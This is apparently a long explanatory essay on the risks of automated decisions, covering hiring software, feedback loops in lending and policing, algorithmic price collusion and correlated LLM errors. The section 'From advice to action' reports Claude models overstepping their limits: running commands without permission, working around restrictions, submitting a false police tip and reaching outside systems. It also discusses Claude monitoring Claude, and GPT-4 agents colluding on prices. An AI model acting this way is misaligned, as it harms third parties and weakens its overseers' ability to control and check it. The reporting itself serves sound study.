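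The ensemble is therefore good in theory but may not be practical. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that building one from the opinions of hiring managers at every firm would mean asking all of them about each candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A vendor that sells its existing model to more employers gets none of the ensemble's benefit, because the model gains no new information.

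### Leaving some places to chance

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study, proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening. According to Hedden and Raghavan, her argument comes from contractualism, the view that a system is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. By that standard, people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion without just shifting it to others. Creel holds that an applicant has had a chance only if a human considers the application.

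Suppose each employer gets 1,000 applications and its recruiters can read 100. They could read the algorithm's top 80 and pick the other 20 at random from the remaining 920. An applicant whom the algorithm always ranks near the bottom would then have a 2% chance of being read by a person at each employer, and a 42% chance of being read at least once over 25 applications. If recruiters read only the top 100, that applicant would have no chance. The drawback is that recruiters would no longer read the applications ranked 81st to 100th unless the random draw picked them.

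Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They also argue that a human reading does an applicant little good if it doesn't lead to a job, and they doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when some candidates are better qualified than others. This last objection is good where the ranking is accurate but weaker where nobody has checked it, as at pymetrics, because the employer doesn't know whether the person in 81st place is better than the person in 300th. The lottery would also help employers find out, because they could see how well the low-ranked applicants hired through it perform. Hedden and Raghavan themselves suggest that randomization might bring back some of the benefits of having separate algorithms.

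### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may help settle whether a software vendor is legally responsible for discrimination across thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and he alleges that all of them rejected him, some within hours.

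Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that in July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In May 2025, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that whether Workday's AI disadvantages older applicants is the same question for all of them, even if some employers relied on it more than others. Workday objected that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Lin answered that "allegedly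 widespread discrimination" was no reason to refuse to notify them.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in mid-2026 Lin let the claims under California law proceed and refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claim. But she held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, so the plaintiffs can't see them.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives their figures for 2024, when employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about 13 applications for each offer, so most applications would have failed with any software. If every application had the same chance of success,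 about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. For people with half the average chance, it would be about one in 50. A long run of rejections is therefore weak evidence of discrimination by itself, and the plaintiffs need statistics on how the software treated different groups.

Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is "no evidence" its AI ever scored most of these people. It also in effect denies that there is a monoculture, saying that two different companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge, using different data, and that each customer switches the features on and adjusts them for itself.

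Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence both at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison proves little, because people join such a lawsuit after being turned down and would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the software were biased. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each employer before and after it switched a feature on. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, although Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used instead.

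Under Lin's 2025 order, plaintiffs can prove a disparate impact from the net effect of a single policy, even if the policy has none at some employers. But a net figure can hide discrimination, as the pooled pymetrics data did, so finding no overall disparity at Workday wouldn't rule out serious disparities in particular jobs. Lin will hear both of Workday's arguments on March 9, 2027. Her decision will determine whether the applicants can sue as a group, but it won't settle whether the software discriminates.

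## What happens when decisions change the data and markets they depend on?

A lender that expects a borrower to default usually charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because using them changes the outcomes they predict. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to train or judge it. It is also a form of distribution shift, caused by the system itself.

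Reach has been part of this idea from the start. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose that 6% of a group of borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate. The lender charges more as predicted risk rises, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 points to the real one:

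Actual default rate = 6% + 0.4 × predicted default rate

The lender's first model, fitted to old loans at the lowest interest rate, predicts a 6% default rate. The lender sets its interest rates based on that prediction, and 8.4% of the new loans default. Retrained on those loans, the model predicts 8.4%, but the next default rate is 9.4%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point, because retraining the model on the data it has helped generate produces the same model.

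A stable point can be a bad outcome. When the model predicts a 10% default rate, four of every ten defaults happen only because the lender expected them. A model that predicted no defaults, and so gave everyone the lowest rate, would have a smaller average squared error (0.06 instead of 0.09), because rarer defaults are easier to predict. But the lender can't see this in its records, since the model predicts 10% and 10% of borrowers default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an analyst can check whether a model is stable using only the data from that model. Showing that it is the best model requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. The lender could learn some of this by giving a random sample of borrowers the lowest rate, though it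 would lose some interest.

Retraining doesn't always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions

Distance from the stable point after k retrainings ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × distance at the start

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how sharply the slope of the error measure changes with the data, and γ how strongly the error measure curves around its minimum. For squared error β and γ are equal, so in the lending example the ratio is 0.4 and five retrainings remove 99% of the gap. If the ratio is 1 or more, the model may never settle. Suppose police patrol a district heavily whenever a model puts the chance of a burglary at 50% or more, and that a burglary always happens without the patrols and never happens with them. If the model predicts 1, the patrols prevent the burglary, so the retrained model predicts 0. The patrols then stay away, a burglary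 happens, and the next model predicts 1 again. An example by Perdomo and colleagues has this structure. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that the model settles in more cases if it is also retrained on data from its earlier versions. The older data damp the swings, but the model may still settle at a poor point.

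The 0.4 depends partly on how much of the market uses the score. If the score governed only a quarter of what these people borrow, the figure might be 0.1, and the default rate would settle at 6.7% instead of 10%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this influence called performative power, the average amount by which a firm can change people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple model, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering identical services have none, because customers can switch between them. The result for two firms assumes they decide separately, since a borrower gains nothing by switching if both lenders buy the same score.

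### Patrols that go where police have already been

Police software that predicts where crime will occur can have a worse version of the same problem, because the police may record a crime only if they are there to see it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colors. Each ball represents a past crime record, and its color shows whether the record came from district A or district B. Every day the police draw a ball, send the patrol to the matching district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

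Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to A and 11% of its visits to B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 11/21 of their time in B, or 52.4%. If the urn starts out evenly split, the next new record comes from B with probability 52.4%. But once B has 52.4% of the records, it also gets 52.4% of the patrols, and the chance that the next record comes from B rises to 54.8%. The software counts the difference in crime twice, once in where it sends patrols and once in what they find. B's share of patrols cannot settle at any level between 0 and 100%, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all of them.

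One proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the police should keep a crime found in A with probability 10% and one found in B with probability 90%. If the crime rates are equal, the two districts then add records at the same pace. Residents' reports also help, because they come from places without a patrol.

| Records used | B's eventual share of patrols |
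|---|---|
| Crimes found by patrols | 100% |
| Crimes found by patrols and reported by residents, equally weighted | 53.6% |
| Crimes found by patrols, with the correction | 52.4% |

The 100% is a limit that a city could take a very long time to approach. If each district starts with 100 records and the police never delete any, B has 60% of the patrols after about 14,000 records but needs about 3.5 trillion to reach 90%. Real systems discard old records, which speeds up the shift. If each record has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, as in one of the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, B typically reaches 90% in a little over six years.

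For districts this similar, the starting records matter more than runaway feedback. Suppose crime is equal in both, but past patrols left 60 records in the first and 40 in the second. The first district's long-run share of patrols is then random, with an average of 60%, so the software tends to preserve the old imbalance and cannot detect the error.

The larger the difference between districts, the faster feedback exaggerates it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, where the district with the most records had 609 and the next had 379. Estimated drug incidents were 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. In the urn simulation, it eventually received all of them. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial system, its allocations varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right share, even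 when many reports from residents were included. The correction brought the allocations close to the right share, though they remained noisy.

The correction works only if patrols record and residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. If people in one district have given up calling the police, the data will be wrong even without a loop. The model also leaves out deterrence, which would weaken the loop by reducing crime where patrols go.

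There is little field evidence. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analyzed a randomized trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of the three researchers had helped found PredPol. The trial is good evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts over that period, but both relied on police records, so it can't rule out a feedback loop that affected both. The trial also concerned crimes such as burglary and car theft, for which the loop should be weak because victims often report them.

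*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) studied a Chicago list of people whom a model rated as likely to be involved in gun violence. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. This is consistent with predictions leading to arrests. In a feedback loop, those arrests would also raise later predictions and bring still more police, but nobody has shown this in the field.

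This kind of feedback loop gets stronger as the software assigns more of the patrols, because fewer records come from patrols it didn't assign. A city that sent a fifth of its patrols to random places would keep getting usable data from every district. How widely the records are used also matters, because arrests feed into the risk scores that courts use.

### Zillow Offers

In a market, the other party can accept or reject an automated decision, and may know more than the software. The property website Zillow lost money this way. Its Zillow Offers program used price forecasts to buy homes directly from their owners, then resold them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the program bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, so Zillow didn't yet know what most of its recent purchases would sell for.

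In November Zillow closed the program and announced that it would cut a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. Zillow would keep adding to its losses for weeks after it knew about the problem, whereas Knight Capital could stop trading the same morning. The division that included the program lost $422 million in the quarter, according to Inman (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

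A company can lose money by buying at forecast prices even when the forecasts are right on average. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 1,000 homes, half of them $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, so the average error is zero. Owners know about damp basements and road noise, so 80% accept the high offers and only 20% accept the low ones. Zillow then buys 400 homes for too much and 100 for too little, overpaying by an average of $12,000. On 9,680 homes, that would come to about $116 million. Testing the forecasts on all 1,000 homes would not reveal the problem, because the loss comes from which owners accept.

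Competition makes this worse. If three companies with independent errors of this kind bid for every home, at least one bid will be too high seven times out of eight, and the owner will accept that bid. A company can reduce its overpayment by lowering every offer, but it will then buy fewer homes.

Errors about individual homes partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, but errors about the whole market don't. If prices rise by five percentage points less than the model predicted, a company holding $4 billion of homes has $200 million less than it expected, however many homes it holds. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the market, saying that "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had expected consistent profits only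 at a large scale, and decided that reaching it would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile. Growth would have spread its fixed costs over more homes but increased the loss from a single wrong forecast of the market.

Zillow's published figures don't show how much of the loss came from owners' choices and how much from the market, or whether Zillow's buying raised local prices. If it did, Zillow's own overpayments would have raised the home values estimated by a model that learned from recent sales, and this effect would have grown with Zillow's share of sales.

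### Higher prices without an agreement

Zillow lost money by bidding against well-informed owners. When sellers use software against each other, customers may be the ones who lose.

Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 liters a day at a profit of 10 cents a liter, or €100. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 500 liters from the other, it makes €120 a day. If its rival takes a week to match the cut, the first station earns an extra €140 before both drop to €80 a day. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, the first station gains almost nothing before its profit drops to €80 a day. A program that tries different prices and keeps the profitable ones could therefore learn not to start a price war, without any contact between the owners. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it may be legal in the US, where antitrust law mostly targets agreements.

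Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested the idea with simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program was given the previous round's prices and learned by trial and error which price earned most in the long run. With two sellers, the programs made about 85% of a perfect cartel's extra profit. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one of two programs to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

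The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At one price change a day, that would take centuries, and real costs and customers would change in the meantime. A firm could train its software in a simulation first, but the software would then compete with software trained differently. Language models may not need such long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market, and the agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds without being told to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions changed how high the prices went, which is a concern if many firms copy the same instructions. All of these results come from small, artificial markets.

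The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that adopted the software, but didn't rise at adopters with no competitor nearby. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. This suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition, because a better understanding of customers should have helped isolated stations too. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had no list of adopters. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as faster responses to rivals, and something else could have changed at the same time.

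### RealPage

Tacit collusion doesn't require a shared supplier, but a shared supplier can also pool competitors' private data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department (2025) alleged that RealPage had collected a huge amount of sensitive data from competing landlords, and that other software companies couldn't compete unless they made similar deals. The department also alleged that the software used this nonpublic data to set rents and had features that limited rent cuts.

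A common adviser could raise rents by recommending increases that would lose money for one owner alone but are profitable for its clients as a group. Suppose a building has 100 apartments at $2,000 a month, and a $40 increase would drive away three tenants. The owner would gain $3,880 from the other 97 and lose $6,000, so the increase would be unprofitable. But if half of the departing tenants move into vacant apartments in other buildings that use the same software, its clients as a group lose only $3,000, and the increase is profitable for them. In this example, the group profits once more than about 35% of departing tenants end up with another client. Below that share, even an adviser designed to maximize its clients' joint profit would have no reason to recommend the increase. The lawsuits were about whether RealPage's software did anything like this, and no court has decided the question.

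Several of the cases have ended in settlements. RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). A court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that case on October 15, 2026, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The landlords who are paying deny wrongdoing. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official claims website, doesn't list RealPage among the settling defendants. Renters can file claims until January 29, 2027.

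Other cases continue. According to Law360, the judge in Tennessee ruled in July 2026 that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for residents covered by the private settlements. New York has banned landlords from using such software to set rents, but a federal judge has temporarily blocked part of the law. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought RealPage was "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment.

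Economists disagree about how much the software raised rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster than others in booms but also cut them more in downturns. A landlord with better information would do the same when acting alone, and this can leave fewer apartments empty. They also found higher rents where more buildings used the software, and estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of some 4.2 million apartments. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated about $70 a month for the apartments affected. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe. Even the lower estimate implies about $1.3 billion a year in extra rent, so the renters' settlements, which cover seven years, would equal less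 than four months of the harm. If the higher rents came from better information about demand, the harm could be much smaller.

Under the Justice Department's settlement, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, and it may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, and a court-appointed monitor will check compliance. In lending and policing, fresh data from outside the loop help to correct a system's mistakes. Here the fresh data came from competitors and may have helped to keep prices up, so the remedy makes the software's information older and less local. This should make it harder for one program to coordinate a neighborhood's rents through private data, but separate programs could still learn from public rents alone that undercutting is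 unprofitable.

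## What changes when one general-purpose AI model acts in many fields?

A flaw in software that sets rents can raise rents in a thousand buildings, but it can't put a wrong dose in a patient's file. A flaw in a large language model can affect many fields, because the same model may summarize records for a clinic, draft documents for a law firm and answer a shop's customers. The developer trains one model on an enormous amount of text, and customers adapt it with prompts (written instructions) and tools, such as a database or a web browser.

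Suppose a model fills in a missing number with a plausible guess in one document out of 1,000. In a clinic the number might be a dose, in a law firm a deadline, and in a shop a refund. A customer who tests the model on 300 documents has a 74% chance of missing the fault. If all customers together process a million documents a day, the model makes about 1,000 such guesses a day. The developer can't check for the fault in every setting, because customers may create new ones at any time.

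Zhang and Coston's experiment is a small example of the same flaw appearing in two fields. The language models they tested mostly left out the same correction when they wrote prediction code for child welfare and for healthcare.

What counts as a flaw also depends on the job. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* that a lawyer drafting a contract needs precision, while someone looking for ideas may want inventive output even if some of it is wrong. They compared the AI systems in reported workplace incidents with what workers wanted for the same tasks, and attributed 83% of the incidents to a mismatch. Workers had often wanted precise, insightful or personal systems but got basic, simple or general ones. Incidents with overly imaginative systems became more common as generative AI spread.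 The percentage is shaky because it relies on judging from news reports whether each incident would have happened with a different kind of system. But a developer whose one model has to serve both the lawyer and the person looking for ideas still faces conflicting demands.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Clinics and law firms that use language models from different companies still share more flaws than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards that test models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

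| | Helm leaderboard | HuggingFace leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |

On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 14 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buyers who all choose the most accurate models will therefore tend to get similar mistakes, even from different suppliers.

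Some of this agreement may not reflect shared flaws. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also pick the same ones more often than chance. And where the answer key is mistaken, accurate models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong, which could explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from the researchers' ratings were also correlated. But if a researcher misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

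Kim and colleagues describe another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It used a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. Ross and colleagues found the same trend in their trading scenarios. These studies used different tasks and measures, so they support the trend but not the 60% figure. The models on the leaderboards date from mid-2025 or earlier. Newer models get fewer such questions wrong, but if the trend has continued, their remaining errors will be more alike.

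### Using one model to check another

Correlated errors matter a great deal when one model checks another's work. Companies often use models this way because human reviewers are slow and expensive. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model, also wrong 10% of the time, answers the same questions, and a person looks at every disagreement. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on about ten questions and choose the same wrong answer on about three, so the person never sees those three.

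Now suppose the second model also gets half of those 100 questions wrong, and in 60% of those cases it chooses the same wrong answer as the first. The check misses the 30 errors on which the models agree. It still catches the other 70, which may make it well worth running, but someone who knew only the two error rates would expect it to catch 97.

Kim and colleagues had models judge other models, using each judge's own answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family, because it marked shared wrong answers as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A hospital that used one model to choose between two others might therefore pick the worse one. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors against known answers,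 separately for each model it grades.

### From advice to action

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, may send a form or a payment before anyone reads what it did. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, removing that human step raises the share of failures that lead to harm.

Agents also work in many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task goes wrong about 18% of the time. An agent that checks its results and can undo them will do better, but an early mistake can make later steps worse. Suppose a shop needs 60 bottles, which come in cases of 12, and its purchasing agent treats a case as one bottle. It orders 60 cases instead of five, pays for them, rents extra storage and then cuts the price to clear the stock. A manager who reviews only the price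 cut will find it reasonable, because the shop does have too much stock.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The same persistence that is useful when the obstacle is a bug in the user's own program is harmful when the obstacle is a limit that another organization has set on purpose.

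### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, claiming that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

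Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", which appears to be right for this one. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip, on September 28, and the police say it told them on October 7. A rule requiring prompt notification would therefore have removed only the last nine days of the delay.

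A spam filter that the police already had kept the impact small, and Anthropic's own monitoring played no part. The department also worried about automated tools adding to the tips it has to check. If agents sent 10,000 false tips and the filter caught 99% of them, detectives would still have to deal with 100, some about innocent people.

Anthropic also reported that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In response, the White House told all AI companies that they must now report such incidents, but it didn't specify a penalty for failing to do so.

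More seriously, Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems in four cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The search missed some transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August.

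Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years, so some automated review was unavoidable. But correlated errors are most likely in arrangements like this, where a Claude model reviews Claude models. The review found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although a search can find incidents that people already know about and still miss a kind that nobody has recognized.

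The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unapproved actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs (21%). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off, so this rate doesn't indicate how often a model would do this in an office or a shop.

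### When a supplier withdraws a model

Customers can also suffer when a model that works well suddenly becomes unavailable. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models for every customer that evening. It could not check users' nationality in real time, according to The State of AI, an industry website. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

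Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. The State of AI reported that sessions in progress failed and that new requests went to a weaker model. For some users, the weaker model could be worse than an outage because it is harder to notice. Staff at a clinic, for example, may not notice that the software's summaries now leave out more. The clinic would have tested only the model it chose.

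*Frontier model offline by official order* (Chizhik, 2026) points out that how a customer had built its own systems determined whether it had an outage or switched smoothly. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could switch without changing supplier. That option wouldn't have helped much a week earlier, on June 5, when many Claude models had elevated error rates for over three hours, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*.

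A second supplier protects customers against outages and, to a lesser extent, against wrong answers, since the two suppliers' models may make the same mistakes. If each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, a customer who depends on one loses the service for about 88 hours a year. A customer who can use either loses it for about 53 minutes a year, provided that the outages are independent. They would not be independent if a government order covered both suppliers.

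The withdrawal was a mild test of dependence because Anthropic had launched the two models only three days earlier, so few customers could have built much around them. The News International's *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports that only a small number of users had Mythos 5. Losing a model that hospitals and courts had used for two years would probably do much more damage, particularly if they no longer had staff who could do the work without it.

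### What a general model can do better

A general model may also avoid some mistakes that narrow systems make. A language model that read the whole file of the amputee recorded as having no foot problems could connect that entry with the amputation, since its training text covers medicine as well as forms. It could also take account of a letter explaining that a loan applicant earns most of the year's income in summer, while a formula fitted to fixed columns of data would not use the letter.

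But a model can identify a problem without acting on it, as the newer models in Zhang and Coston's experiment often did. The customer also has to give the model a way to pass an unusual case to a person. If the model can only choose between "approve" and "deny", what it infers from the file won't help the amputee much.

The other advantage is that one repair can reach every user. Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make unintended actions less likely. If this works, it should help on police websites, on visa forms, and in uses that Anthropic has never tested. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That protects outsiders from Anthropic's tests but not from agents that its customers run on the web.

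In the example of the guessed numbers, a good report from one clinic could lead the developer to fix the fault for the law firm and the shop too. With three separate narrow systems, the clinic's report would help only other users of the clinic's software. But changing a general model can also affect uses that already worked. A model that gives up more readily when it meets a restriction is safer on a government website, but it may abandon a clinic's task because of a mistyped file name. Each customer therefore has to test the repaired model on its own work.

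## How do automated decisions compare with human ones, and does human review help?

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, its caseworkers went back to screening welfare applications themselves, and caseworkers make mistakes too. The harm a system adds is the harm from its errors minus the harm from the errors people would have made in its place. Human errors can do a lot of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, cites estimates that diagnostic errors affect about 12 million US adults in outpatient care each year, and that about 795,000 people in the US die or become permanently disabled each year because of a diagnostic error.

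Human decisions can also be biased. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report that judges in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money bail from Black defendants than from White ones. That gap could partly reflect differences between the cases, so they also compared Black and White defendants whose release had been a close decision, and concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants.

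People and software get different cases wrong, so comparing their error rates isn't quite enough. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 out of 1,000 patients and a program misdiagnoses 60, of whom 20 are patients the doctors also get wrong. Replacing the doctors spares 80 patients a wrong diagnosis but gives one to 40 others. A hospital that always knew which of the two to believe would make only 20 errors. People review a machine's decisions in the hope of achieving this, but success depends on the reviewer recognizing the 40 cases in which the program is wrong and the doctor is right.

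### Choosing whom to jail

The best-known evidence that an algorithm could beat experts at a legal decision is a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017, journal version 2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted a model to arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would miss their court dates. In a simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced missed court dates by up to about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the number in jail by up to about 42% with no more missed dates. They found similar results in national data.

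These numbers depend on outcomes nobody observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that when a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 who have relatives in the courtroom, and six of them miss their court dates. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have missed theirs. A model fitted to the records and the known outcomes predicts a 10% risk for everyone. If a court relies on the model to release the 40 as well, it will expect four of them to miss their court dates, but 16 will.

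Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who received similar cases. Say a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 180 miss court, while a strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. The researchers can have the model pick 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 60 of those 100 missed court, the remaining 800 include only 120 who did, compared with the strict judge's 150. Every outcome in this comparison is known because all of these defendants were released. But the comparison tests only how well the model chooses more people to jail, while the 42% figure is about releasing people whom judges had jailed.

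A second model, which predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior, helped explain the judges' errors. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was noise, meaning that judges responded to details unrelated to the risk. Software at least doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same record the same score every time.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Randomized trials avoid the problem of missing outcomes. The largest in this field, MASAI, tested AI in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. The table scales the results to 100,000 women in each group.

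| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 500 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result | 155 | 176 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

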